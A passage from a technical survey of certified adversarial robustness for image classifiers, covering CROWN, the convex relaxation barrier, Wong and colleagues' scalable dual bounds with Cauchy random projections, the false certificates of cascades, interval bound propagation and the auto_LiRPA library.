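| MNIST, 3 layers, 1,024 units each | 0.0222 | 0.148 | 7 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 1,024 units each | 0.0082 | 0.130 | 16 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, 2,048 units each | 0.0009 | 0.019 | 21 | 37 |

Weng and colleagues found linear programs infeasible for networks with more than 4,000 neurons, so the speed was an advance. The certificates were much less impressive. The average certified radius on the CIFAR-10 network is less than a quarter of one brightness step (about 0.0039 when pixel values span a range of 1), so no other digital image lies within it. Adversarial training raised the average radius on the three-layer MNIST network from 0.022 to 0.173.

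### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid and tanh functions are S-shaped. They curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones, and CROWN chooses its lines accordingly:

- If the whole range is positive, the upper line is a tangent to the curve and the lower line joins the curve's two end points.
- If the whole range is negative, the upper line joins the end points and the lower line is a tangent.
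- If the range includes zero, the upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve at some d ≥ 0, while the lower line passes through the right end point and touches the curve at some d ≤ 0.

The tangent point d has no simple formula, so CROWN finds it by binary search. If d lies outside the input range, CROWN instead uses the line through the curve's two end points. For tanh on inputs between −1 and 1, the upper line touches the curve at about 0.46 and has a slope of about 0.82. At the right end, the line is 0.11 above the curve.

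CROWN also changes the lower line for unstable ReLUs, using slope 1 if u ≥ |ℓ| and slope 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the line and the ReLU, which usually tightens the bound, but not always. In the variant of the two-unit example where the margin is C + a₁, the true minimum is C. With ℓ = −2 and u = 2, CROWN uses slope 1 and gives a lower bound of C − 2, while Fast-Lin's slope of ½ gives C − 1. On the larger test networks, the rule increased the certified radius by 19% to 26% on average, and CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to run as Fast-Lin.

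Curved activations added little to the running time. On a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 2,048 units per layer, Zhang and colleagues' verifier took 49 seconds per image with ReLUs and 60 with tanh. The certified radius for tanh was about half that for ReLUs.

For a network with m layers of n units, the running time grows as m²n³. The factor n³ comes from multiplying two n-by-n matrices, and m² comes from repeating the backward calculation for every layer to find its ranges. Verification therefore takes eight times as long when the width of a fully connected network doubles. Both papers tested only fully connected networks, and Weng and colleagues left the structure of convolutional layers to future work.

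Two further methods added support for missing operations. DeepPoly, published in January 2019 by the same group as DeepZ, bounds ReLUs with the same lines as CROWN and also covers max pooling. Salman and colleagues note that DeepPoly and DeepZ also account for floating-point rounding, so rounding errors cannot invalidate a proof. CNN-Cert, from November 2018, works on convolutions directly instead of writing them out as large matrices. It also has rules for max pooling, residual blocks and batch normalisation in a trained network.

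### Was the summary of May 2018 fair?

The next table compares these methods with the earlier ones. "Wiring" means the connections for which each method was derived or tested, and sizes are numbers of hidden units. The ResNet result for the mixed-integer solver comes from the 2019 version of that paper.

| Method | Wiring | Activations | Norms | Used in training | Size and time in tests | Growth of cost at worst |
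|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, 2017 | sequential | ReLU | ℓ∞ | no | 300; 6 s to 4 h | exponential |
| Mixed-integer solver, 2017 | skip connections | piecewise linear | ℓ∞, ℓ1, ℓ2 | no | 107,496 (ResNet); 15 s | exponential |
| Local slope bound, 2017 | one hidden layer | softplus | ℓ2 | through a surrogate | 1,024 | square of units |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation, November 2017 | sequential | ReLU | ℓ∞ | yes | 4,804; 3 ms per training image | square of units |
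| January certificate, 2018 | one hidden layer | slopes from 0 to 1 | ℓ∞ | yes | 500; 8 h per network | inputs × units per step |
| Lagrangian dual, March 2018 | sequential | any | any of the three | no | several layers; up to 300 s per rival | one network pass per step |
| Fast-Lin, April 2018 | sequential | ReLU | ℓ∞, ℓ1, ℓ2 | no | over 10,000; 37 s | depth² × width³ |
| AI2, May 2018 | sequential | ReLU, max pooling | ℓ∞ | no | convolutional networks | square of units for zonotopes |
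| November relaxation, 2018 | sequential | ReLU | ℓ∞, ℓ2 | no | 500; 25 min per rival | cube of inputs plus units |
| CROWN, November 2018 | sequential | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and others | ℓ∞, ℓ1, ℓ2 | no | over 10,000; 49 s | depth² × width³ |
| CNN-Cert, November 2018 | residual blocks | as CROWN, max pooling | ℓ∞, ℓ1, ℓ2 | no | convolutional networks | below CROWN on convolutions |

In May 2018 Wong and colleagues wrote that AI2 and the Lagrangian dual applied to simple feedforward architectures without skip connections, and that both only verified existing networks. This accurately describes what the two groups had demonstrated by then. CROWN, CNN-Cert and the ResNet result came later.

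The mathematics behind these verifiers allowed skip connections. A skip connection adds two sets of values, and a zonotope can add them exactly because both are written in terms of the same unknowns. If the rival class in the two-unit example also receives x₁ directly, its score becomes 2e₁ + 1 + ½e₃ + ½e₄, which is at most 4. The true maximum is 3, so the error is still 1, the same as without the link. In the backward recursion, the coefficients that reach a layer along two paths add up. Dvijotham and colleagues had already claimed that their method applied to general architectures, including recurrent networks.

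AI2 verified convolutional networks with max pooling when Wong and Kolter were designing their networks to avoid it. Fast-Lin ran on networks with more than twice as many units as Wong and Kolter's MNIST network. On networks of that size, weak certificates were a bigger obstacle than running time.

These methods were soon used to train networks as well as verify them. In March 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues remarked that one could train a network by adjusting its weights and the multipliers together, without finding the best multipliers at each step. *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows how to use the dual in training. By July 2018, three of AI2's creators were also training networks with abstract interpretation, using DiffAI.

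### The limit these methods share

In 2019 Salman and colleagues showed that all the fast methods above share a limit on how tight their bounds can be. They considered every method that relaxes each activation separately, replacing its curve over the range from ℓ to u with a convex region that contains it. For a ReLU, the tightest such region is the triangle that Wong and Kolter used. Zonotopes, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly all use regions that contain the triangle, so none can give a better bound than the linear program built from triangles.

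The Lagrangian dual looked like a way around this, because it keeps the activations exact. The theorem rules that out. For given ranges ℓ and u,

best bound from the Lagrangian dual = minimum margin under the tightest separate relaxations ≤ true minimum margin

The equality holds for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activations, and for max pooling over non-overlapping windows. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. In the two-unit example the barrier is C − 3, so no method in this family can certify the version with C = 2.5.

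To find out how much this matters in practice, they computed the limit itself by solving linear programs for the range of every hidden unit and then for every incorrect class. A network with 10,000 neurons needs roughly 10,000 of these programs per image, and the whole study needed about 100 million. The work took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

The next table gives some of the results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The last three columns give upper bounds on the error an attacker can cause. The exact solver had a time limit of one hour per problem.

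| Training | ε | Error under PGD attack | Exact solver | Tightest linear programs | Wong and Kolter's fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| certified | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the adversarially trained network, the gap between the fast bound and the attack result is 55 percentage points, and the tightest linear programs reduce it by only 10. For the certified network, the exact solver finished every problem, so 14.45% is the true robust error, and the fast bound is already within 4 points of it.

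Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the radii at which PGD succeeded, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller, even with the tightest linear programs. On CIFAR-10 they were 1.5 to 2 times smaller. Some of this gap may arise because PGD missed closer adversarial examples.

The barrier matters less for certified training, which can steer a network towards weights that suit a loose bound. Salman and colleagues give the example of interval bounds, which are even looser but had produced state-of-the-art certified networks.

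For networks that already exist, a verifier has to use information that is lost when each ReLU is relaxed separately. The semidefinite relaxation and the exact solvers do this. Another option is to relax each ReLU together with the separate values that make up its input, as Anderson and colleagues did in 2018 to speed up an exact solver. In the two-unit example, x₁ is never more than 1, so a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding these gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2, which is exact and certifies the version with C = 2.5. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) builds inequalities of this kind into a fast propagation method, which verified more than the best possible method that relaxes each ReLU separately.

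## Skip connections and random projections, May 2018

In early 2018, the linear relaxation of Wong and Kolter was the only certified training method that had worked on networks with several layers. But it required sequential networks, and its memory use grew with the square of the number of hidden units. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong and colleagues removed both limits. They derived the dual network in a new way that lets any layer take input from any earlier one, and they used a small set of random vectors to replace the calculation that needed quadratic memory. They also combined several networks into a cascade to lower the robust error, but other researchers later showed that a cascade's certificates can be false.

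### A separate bound for each layer

In the general form given in the first section, each layer is a sum of functions of all the layers before it:

zᵢ = fᵢ₁(z₁) + … + fᵢ,ᵢ₋₁(zᵢ₋₁), for i = 2, …, k

The aim is still a lower bound on the margin c·zₖ over all inputs z₁ in the ball. For each layer, the method adds νᵢ·(zᵢ − fᵢ₁(z₁) − … − fᵢ,ᵢ₋₁(zᵢ₋₁)) to the margin, where νᵢ can be any vector of multipliers. In a real run of the network, the bracket is zero, so the margin doesn't change. Setting νₖ = −c cancels the terms in zₖ.

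The next step is to regroup the remaining terms. Because skip connections rule out treating the equations one at a time, Wong and colleagues collect all the terms that contain the same layer's values:

νᵢ·zᵢ − νᵢ₊₁·fᵢ₊₁,ᵢ(zᵢ) − … − νₖ·fₖᵢ(zᵢ)

The margin equals −ν₁·z₁ plus these expressions for layers 1 to k − 1. Each expression depends on only one layer. Minimising them separately ignores the links between layers, which can only lower the total, so the sum of the minima is a lower bound.

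Wong and colleagues describe these minima with conjugate functions. The conjugate of a function f is f*(y) = max (x·y − f(x)), taken over all x. Each minimum above is the negative of a conjugate, where f is zero if the values sent on from layer i are the ones the network would compute from zᵢ, and infinite otherwise. The exact conjugate may be hard to compute, but any upper bound hᵢ on it will do:

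J = −ν₁·x₀ − ε‖ν₁‖\* − h₁ − … − hₖ₋₁

Here ‖·‖\* is the dual norm, which is ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ ball and ℓ2 for an ℓ2 ball.

For a linear layer Wz + b, the expression is νᵢ·z − νᵢ₊₁·(Wz + b). Its minimum is −νᵢ₊₁·b if νᵢ = Wᵀνᵢ₊₁, and minus infinity otherwise. The ReLU gives the same fractions Dᵢ and the same term ℓ·max(0, ν) as in the original dual network. Each operation therefore needs only a rule for passing ν backwards and a bound h, a pair that Wong and colleagues call a dual layer. A program can assemble the dual of a whole network from these pairs, much as deep learning software builds a gradient from those of single operations.

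### A residual block and its dual

A typical residual block has two linear layers, two ReLUs and a skip connection that adds the block's input z₁ before the second ReLU.

| Step | Block, from input to output | Dual, from output to input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₂ = W₁z₁ + b₁ | ν₄ = D₄ν₅ |
| 2 | z₃ = ReLU(z₂) | ν₃ = W₃ᵀν₄ |
| 3 | z₄ = W₃z₃ + b₃ + z₁ | ν₂ = D₂ν₃ |
| 4 | z₅ = ReLU(z₄) | ν₁ = W₁ᵀν₂ + ν₄ |

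The input z₁ feeds both z₂ and z₄, so ν₁ receives contributions from both ν₂ and ν₄. The dual network keeps the skip connection but reverses it, so it runs from ν₄ to ν₁. The biases b₁ and b₃ appear only in the terms h.

In the two-unit example, suppose a link subtracts x₁ from the rival's score, which becomes a₁ + a₂ − x₁. The backward pass through the hidden units gives (1, 0) at the input, as before, and the link contributes (−1, 0). These sum to (0, 0), so the term ε‖ν₁‖₁ vanishes and J = C − 2, while the true minimum is C − 1. Bounding the two paths separately would give only C − 3 − 1 = C − 4, because x₁ could then be 1 on one path and −1 on the other.

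In *Provably robust neural networks*, the code repository for both papers, Wong and Kolter (2017) provide a module that lets a layer take input from several earlier layers. They list dual layers for linear layers, convolutions and ReLUs, all of which can be used with skip connections.

### Other activations and batch normalisation

The new derivation does not require linear layers and activations to alternate, so max pooling followed by a ReLU becomes two consecutive dual layers.

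In principle, the method works with any activation whose conjugate can be bounded. Wong and colleagues derive a dual layer for hardtanh, which clips its input to the range from −1 to 1, and refer readers to Dvijotham and colleagues for the sigmoid, tanh and max pooling formulas. But finding every unit's range efficiently, in a single sweep through the network, requires each dual layer to be linear. For a hardtanh unit whose range extends past both −1 and 1, the relaxation's upper and lower lines have different slopes unless the range is symmetric about zero, and the right slope depends on the sign of ν. Without linear dual layers, each unit's range needs a separate backward pass. All the experiments used ReLUs, and one NeurIPS reviewer objected that the claim about general activations therefore had no empirical support.

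In a finished network, batch normalisation is linear, so its dual layer is exact. The method does not formally cover batch normalisation during training, but Wong and colleagues suggest treating the batch's statistics as constants. The training loss is then a heuristic, but certificates for the finished network remain valid.

Batch normalisation sometimes helped training to converge, but it loosened the bounds and so weakened the certificates. It shifts the inputs of the ReLUs towards zero, where more units are unstable and the triangles are largest.

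### Why Cauchy noise measures an ℓ1 norm

In the exact bound, ‖ν₁‖₁ and the sum of ℓ·max(0, ν) over the unstable ReLUs take the most computation, because they need a separate vector for each input and each unstable ReLU. The ResNet that Wong and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 3,072 inputs and 107,496 hidden units, so the bound could need up to 110,568 vectors.

Their replacement uses random numbers from the standard Cauchy distribution. Its density, 1/(π(1 + t²)), is a symmetric bell shape, but extreme values are so common that the average size of a draw is infinite. Li, Hastie and Church explain why the distribution is useful in *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in l_1*. If R₁, R₂, … are independent standard Cauchy numbers and ν is a vector, the sum ν₁R₁ + ν₂R₂ + … has the same distribution as a single standard Cauchy number multiplied by |ν₁| + |ν₂| + …,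 the ℓ1 norm of ν.

The proof uses the average of exp(itvR), which is exp(−|v||t|) for a standard Cauchy number R and a constant v. For a sum of independent terms these averages multiply, so the absolute values in the exponents add up to the ℓ1 norm. With normally distributed numbers the squares would add up instead, giving the ℓ2 norm.

Half of all standard Cauchy draws lie between −1 and 1, because (2/π)·arctan(1) = ½. The median size of a draw is therefore 1, and the median size of ν·R is ‖ν‖₁. Take ν = (3, −4), whose ℓ1 norm is 7, and suppose that five pairs of draws come out as follows:

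| R₁ | R₂ | 3R₁ − 4R₂ | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| −2.0 | 0.3 | −7.2 | 7.2 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | −6.0 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| −0.7 | 1.5 | −8.1 | 8.1 |

The median size is 7.2, close to the true norm. The mean is 9.3, mostly because of one extreme draw, and it would not converge with more draws. With r draws, the median's typical relative error is about π/(2√r), or 22% for r = 50. Li, Hastie and Church also found that the median is noticeably too high on average when r is 20 or less, but that this bias is negligible when r is above 50.

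The vector ν holds the effect of each input on a hidden unit. Wong and colleagues send r vectors through the dual network instead of one per input. Each vector assigns every input a random number from a Cauchy distribution. Because the dual network is linear, mixing the inputs first gives the same result as computing their effects separately and then mixing those. Each hidden unit ends up with r draws of ν·R, and the median of their absolute values estimates its ‖ν₁‖₁.

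### The sum over unstable ReLUs

The second expensive term contains max(0, ν) instead of an absolute value. The two are related by

max(0, ν) = (|ν| + ν)/2

Since ℓ is negative for every unstable ReLU, ℓ|ν| = −|ℓν|, and the sum becomes

Σ ℓ·max(0, ν) = ½(−Σ|ℓν| + Σ ℓν)

The first sum on the right is an ℓ1 norm, so Cauchy vectors can estimate it if each random number is first multiplied by its unit's ℓ. The second is a plain sum, which one extra vector computes exactly. For example, for two unstable units with ν = (3, −4) and ℓ = −1 for both, the left side is −3 and the right side is ½(−7 + 1) = −3.

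The weights must therefore be ℓ for unstable ReLUs and zero for stable ones. The formula in the main text of Wong and colleagues has zero for unstable units and u/(u − ℓ) for the others, which would leave out the units the sum is meant to cover. The two cases appear to be in the wrong order, but swapping them would not be enough, because the weight for unstable units would then be u/(u − ℓ) instead of ℓ. The proof in the paper's appendix derives the correct weights. Wong's doctoral thesis, *Provable, structured, and efficient methods for robustness of deep networks* (2020), reprints the formula unchanged.

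### What the estimates saved

The number of vectors now depends on the number of layers but not on their width. With r = 50, the method starts 50 random vectors at the input and 51 vectors at each ReLU layer. The CIFAR-10 ResNet has ten ReLU layers, so it needs 560 vectors instead of up to 110,568. If every ReLU were unstable, the exact vectors for one image would contain about 5.4 billion numbers across all the layers and take up 21 gigabytes. The random vectors contain about 22 million numbers and take up 88 megabytes.

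In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact calculation ran out of memory at about 50,000 hidden units, while the estimate took 0.96 seconds for 4.2 million units. On the small MNIST network, Wong and colleagues could reduce r to 10 with little change in the test error. A pass over the training images then took less than a minute on one graphics card and used under 700 megabytes of memory.

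The next table gives the training times with the estimates, where an epoch is one pass over the training images.

| Network | Data | Hidden units | Weights and biases | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | MNIST | 4,804 | 166,406 | 74 |
| Small | CIFAR-10 | 6,244 | 214,918 | 48 |
| Large | MNIST | 48,064 | 1,974,762 | 667 |
| Large | CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 2,466,858 | 466 |
| ResNet | MNIST | 82,536 | 3,254,562 | 2,174 |
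| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 107,496 | 4,214,850 | 1,685 |

The large network has four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 512 units, and the ResNet has four residual blocks. Wong and colleagues report 28,064 hidden units for the large MNIST network. This is probably a misprint for 48,064, since the layers that give 62,464 units on CIFAR-10 give 48,064 on MNIST, and Tjeng and colleagues also report 48,064.

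On CIFAR-10, the ResNet has 17 times as many hidden units as the small network and took 35 times as long per epoch. With quadratic growth, it would have taken about 300 times as long. Time grew faster than the number of units partly because the ResNet is deeper, and each additional layer adds vectors that all later layers must process. Training the ResNet for 60 epochs took about 28 hours.

### An estimate in training, an exact bound afterwards

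The median is as likely to be below the true norm as above it. When it is below, the estimated margin may be higher than the real one, so the training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. This does little harm in training, where the aim is only to push the weights in a useful direction. The small MNIST network reached a robust error of 4.48% with the exact bound and 4.99% with 50 random projections.

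A certificate needs a real bound, so after training Wong and colleagues can return to the exact calculation, which uses much less memory when the software doesn't have to store intermediate results for gradients. If a single image still needs too much memory, their code can split the calculation across several devices. The exact calculation still grows quadratically, but it has to run only once per test image.

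The reviewer who had asked about other activations also argued that an estimated lower bound "is not a lower bound", and proposed replacing "provable" in the title with "statistical guarantees". The objection is fair for the training loss but does not apply to test certificates computed with the exact bound.

For networks too large for the exact calculation, Wong and colleagues describe a certificate that holds with high probability. It replaces the median with a geometric mean, which has a known probability of falling too far below the true norm. The small MNIST network needs 6,572 such estimates, and all of them must be high enough. To make this 99% likely, the method takes the largest of ten geometric means, each from 200 random vectors, and raises it by 28%. The input alone then needs 2,000 vectors but has only 784 pixels, so the exact calculation takes less computation on this network.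 The statistical version would be worth using only for much wider layers.

### Results for single networks

Training began with a small radius and raised it to the target over the first 20 epochs. The errors below are for ℓ∞ balls.

| Data and ε | Network | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 1.37% | 4.99% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 14.87% | 43.10% |
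| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 12.61% | 45.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 38.91% | 52.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 31.28% | 46.59% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ResNet | 31.72% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 72.24% | 79.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 80.56% | 83.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet | 71.33% | 78.22% |

On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the best earlier robust error was 5.82%, from Wong and Kolter's network. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, it was 80%, from Dvijotham and colleagues. Better bounds and larger networks do not fully explain the drop from 80% to 46%, because Dvijotham and colleagues had verified networks that were not trained for certification. Even the small network reached 53%.

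At 8/255, the radius most researchers used when testing defences with attacks, the ResNet classified only 29% of ordinary images correctly and had certificates for 22%. The best adversarially trained network at the time classified 47% correctly under the strongest known attacks, though it had no certificates.

Wong and colleagues also trained for ℓ2 balls, using normally distributed vectors instead of Cauchy ones. They chose the radii so that each ℓ2 ball had roughly the volume of the corresponding ℓ∞ ball, which gave 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255 for CIFAR-10. Their conversion formula gives 36/255 only if the dimension is taken as the 1,024 pixels of an image, rather than all 3,072 colour values, which would give about 63/255. The ResNet's robust error at 36/255 was 48.04%.

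### Cascades and their false certificates

A cascade is a sequence of networks. Wong and colleagues train the first network, remove every training image it certifies, train the second on the rest, and so on. To classify a new image, the cascade tries the networks in order and returns the answer of the first one that produces a certificate. This was meant to make up for the limited capacity of each certified network.

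A cascade of ResNets lowered the reported robust error on CIFAR-10 from 46.11% to 36.41% at ε = 2/255, and from 78.22% to 70.95% at ε = 8/255. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the best cascade reached 3.13%.

Most cascades made more mistakes on unaltered images than single networks did. The ResNet's ordinary error at 2/255 rose from 31.72% to 35.93%, and the small MNIST network's at ε = 0.3 rose from 14.87% to 33.64%. Later networks in a cascade train only on difficult images, and the cascade has no certified answer for an image that none of its networks can certify. At 8/255, where the single networks were already wrong on most images, the ordinary error fell slightly.

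However, these robust errors are not valid bounds. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that a cascade can issue a false certificate even if every certificate from its member networks is true. Suppose that at an image x the first network has no certificate and the second certifies "cat". At a nearby image x′, the first network may certify "dog". An attacker who moves from x to x′ then changes which network gives the answer, so the cascade's answer changes from "cat" to "dog" even though it certified "cat" at x. This violates neither network's certificate, because the first network predicts "dog" at both images and the second predicts "cat" at both.

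Mangal and colleagues built an attack based on this principle and ran it on the cascades that Wong and colleagues released. The last column of the table gives the share of images that the cascade still classified correctly under the attack, which is an upper limit on its true certified accuracy.

| Data and ε | Network | Certified accuracy, best single network | Certified accuracy claimed for the cascade | Accuracy of the cascade under attack |
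|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 94.94% | 96.07% | 17.51% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 95.55% | 96.27% | 13.27% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 56.21% | 65.41% | 7.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |

On MNIST the cascades are much less robust than their best member. On CIFAR-10 their accuracy under attack stayed above the best single network's certified accuracy, so they may still have been an improvement, but this is unproven. Mangal and colleagues did not test the ResNet cascades for ℓ∞ balls, because the released files contained only one network each, but the theorem still removes the guarantee behind the 36.41% and 70.95% results. The certificates of single networks are unaffected, so the best valid results from May 2018 are 3.67% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, and 46.11% and 78.22% on CIFAR-10.

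Wong's 2020 thesis describes a stricter cascade, which withholds the certificate if any network it has consulted disagrees with the first. This blocks the counterexample, since the two networks disagree at x. It also prevents two inputs within ε of each other from receiving different certified answers, although an attacker could still make the cascade abstain. But the thesis gives the same error rates as the 2018 paper, so those rates do not show how much the extra test would increase error.

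Mangal and colleagues propose a vote instead. The combined answer is certified if the certified votes for the winning class outnumber the certified votes for any rival plus all the uncertified votes. This is sound because only uncertified networks can change their vote inside the ball. Mangal and colleagues found it hard to beat the best single network this way on real data, because the networks have to be robust on different images but still overlap enough to form majorities.

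### What larger networks did not solve

The reduced computation made it possible to train larger networks, but their robust error improved less than their size would suggest. At a radius of 2/255, the ResNet had 1.7 times as many hidden units as the large network and took 3.6 times as long to train, yet its robust error was only half a percentage point lower. At the larger radii, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the large network had a higher robust error than the small one.

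Wong and colleagues blame part of this on the weight penalty described earlier, ε‖ν₁‖₁, which drove many weights to zero even in the biggest networks and left much of the added capacity unused. Since the penalty grows with the radius, it may also explain why extra units helped at 0.1 and 2/255 but not at 0.3 and 8/255. Training on simple interval bounds soon gave better results at 8/255, even though those bounds are looser.

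Widening the network eventually stopped helping, even at a small radius. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, Wong and colleagues took a network with two convolutional layers and doubled its width four times. The robust error fell from 6.51% to 5.46%, 4.94% and 4.79%, then rose to 5.27%, which they attribute to overfitting. Adding layers worked better in the range they tried. Going from two convolutional layers to six lowered the error from 5.28% to 4.20%.

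"Scaling provable adversarial defenses" acknowledges that, despite its title, its experiments stop at CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was still out of reach. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many input values as a CIFAR-10 image, and ImageNet's training set has about 26 times as many images. If the time per image grew in proportion to the number of input values, one epoch with the same ResNet would take about 24 days on the same hardware, and 60 epochs would take about four years.

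## Interval bounds and automatic bound propagation, 2018 to 2026

In October 2018, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues broke the records for certified robustness that Wong and colleagues had set in May. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reported networks trained with interval arithmetic, the loosest relaxation described so far, which exact solvers already used as a quick first step. As a training method, it is called interval bound propagation (IBP).

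### A centre and a radius

IBP keeps a lower and an upper limit for each unit and nothing else. In a linear layer it stores them as a centre μ and a radius r, which is half the distance between the limits. The update is

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W|r

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radius needs absolute values because the worst case moves every input in whichever direction raises the output. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. For any activation that never decreases, such as the ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, IBP simply applies the function to both limits.

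Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes two matrix multiplications per linear layer, where an ordinary forward pass takes one, so bounding the whole network takes about as much computation as two forward passes. For the small MNIST network, IBP needs about 11,000 numbers per image, whereas Wong and Kolter's exact calculation could need 9.2 million.

In the two-unit example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. Every entry of |W| is 1, so the inputs to both ReLUs have centre 0 and radius 2. This gives the same box as AI2, with a₁ + a₂ ≤ 4 and a margin of at least C − 4, so IBP certifies neither version.

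Mirman and colleagues had trained networks on boxes with DiffAI earlier in 2018. They also used a tighter hybrid, which keeps exact linear expressions for stable units and uses a box for unstable ones. With the ball centred at (3, 0), where both units are active, the hybrid gives an upper bound of 8 on a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁, compared with 10 from plain intervals.

Gowal and colleagues changed the method at the output layer by subtracting the two classes' weights before computing bounds. If both classes' scores include the same hidden unit, which ranges from 0 to 2, separate bounds on the scores allow the unit to be 0 for the correct class and 2 for the rival at the same time. Subtracting the weights first cancels the shared unit.

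They also introduced the robustness requirement gradually. Their loss is

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the interval bounds)

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0. It then lowers κ, usually to ½, and slowly raises ε to the target radius. Gowal and colleagues found that the slow increase in ε was necessary for stable training and that a final radius somewhat larger than the test radius often improved the results.

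| Data and ε | Best earlier robust error | Robust error with IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% |

The comparison somewhat favours IBP. Gowal and colleagues certified their networks with the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues, allowing ten minutes per image, while the earlier figures of 3.67% and 78.22% come from the looser dual bound. The IBP networks were also larger. On CIFAR-10, the largest had 230,000 hidden units and 17 million parameters, about twice the units and four times the parameters of Wong and colleagues' ResNet.

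Because IBP requires little computation, it made training possible on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A wide ResNet reached a robust error of 93.87% at ε = 1/255, which means it had certificates for only about 6% of the images. A classifier that always gives the same answer would have a robust error of 99.9%, so the network had still learned something certifiable.

### Why the loosest bound trained the best networks

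In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with each of several relaxations and measured the share of images they could certify at ε = 0.3. They also scored each relaxation's tightness on a normally trained network by the area under the curve of certified share against radius, where a higher score means a tighter relaxation.

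| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| DiffAI's hybrid | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter, Fast-Lin, DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

CROWN-IBP (2020) bounds the hidden layers with intervals and the margin with a single CROWN backward pass. The table shows the result of training on this bound throughout, whereas the published training method gradually replaces it with plain IBP.

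The order is almost the reverse of what one would expect, because DiffAI's hybrid certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network, so the best weights for IBP would do at least as well with the hybrid. Jovanović and colleagues prove that, with a perfect training algorithm, a strictly tighter relaxation could never give a worse result. The tighter relaxations must therefore make good weights harder to find.

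Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss, one of which is discontinuity. Suppose the margin is C + a₁, where a₁ is the output of a hidden ReLU unit whose input x₁ + x₂ + b ranges from b − 2 to b + 2. If the bias b is just below zero, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by a flat line and finds a margin of at least C. At b = 0 it switches to a line of slope 1, and the bound drops to C − 2. Training follows the gradient, which does not reflect this drop. DiffAI's hybrid has a similar jump where a unit changes from unstable to stable.

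Wong and Kolter's slope u/(u − ℓ) changes smoothly, so their bound has no such jumps, but it has high sensitivity. The loss curves so sharply as the weights change that the gradient predicts the loss poorly even a short distance away. IBP is continuous and has low sensitivity.

Training can also adapt a network so that its IBP bounds are tighter. If training changed the two hidden units to a₁ = a₂ = ReLU(x₁), the largest possible sum would still be 2, but IBP would compute it exactly because each unit is at most 1. Both versions of the example would then have certificates.

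This explanation is hard to test by changing one property at a time, because when Jovanović and colleagues modified relaxations to improve one property, they often made another worse. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) accepts their account and proposes smoothing the loss with random noise so that training can benefit from tighter bounds.

### Linear bounds for any wiring

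IBP could always handle skip connections, since adding two intervals only requires adding their limits. For the tighter linear methods, researchers had to derive the bounds for each new architecture by hand. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, list separate derivations for ResNets, graph networks, recurrent networks and transformers. They compare this to the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers had to program each network's gradients themselves.

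Their software library, auto_LiRPA, takes a model written in PyTorch, a standard deep learning framework, and derives the bounds automatically. It represents the model as a graph in which each node is one operation and each arrow carries a result to a later operation. The backward version of the calculation works as follows:

1. Give the output node a coefficient of 1 and every other node a coefficient of 0.
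2. Take a node, and use the rule for its operation to replace it with a linear bound in terms of the nodes that feed it.
3. Add the new coefficients to any that those nodes already have, and add the constant to a running total.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then minimise the resulting linear function over the ball.

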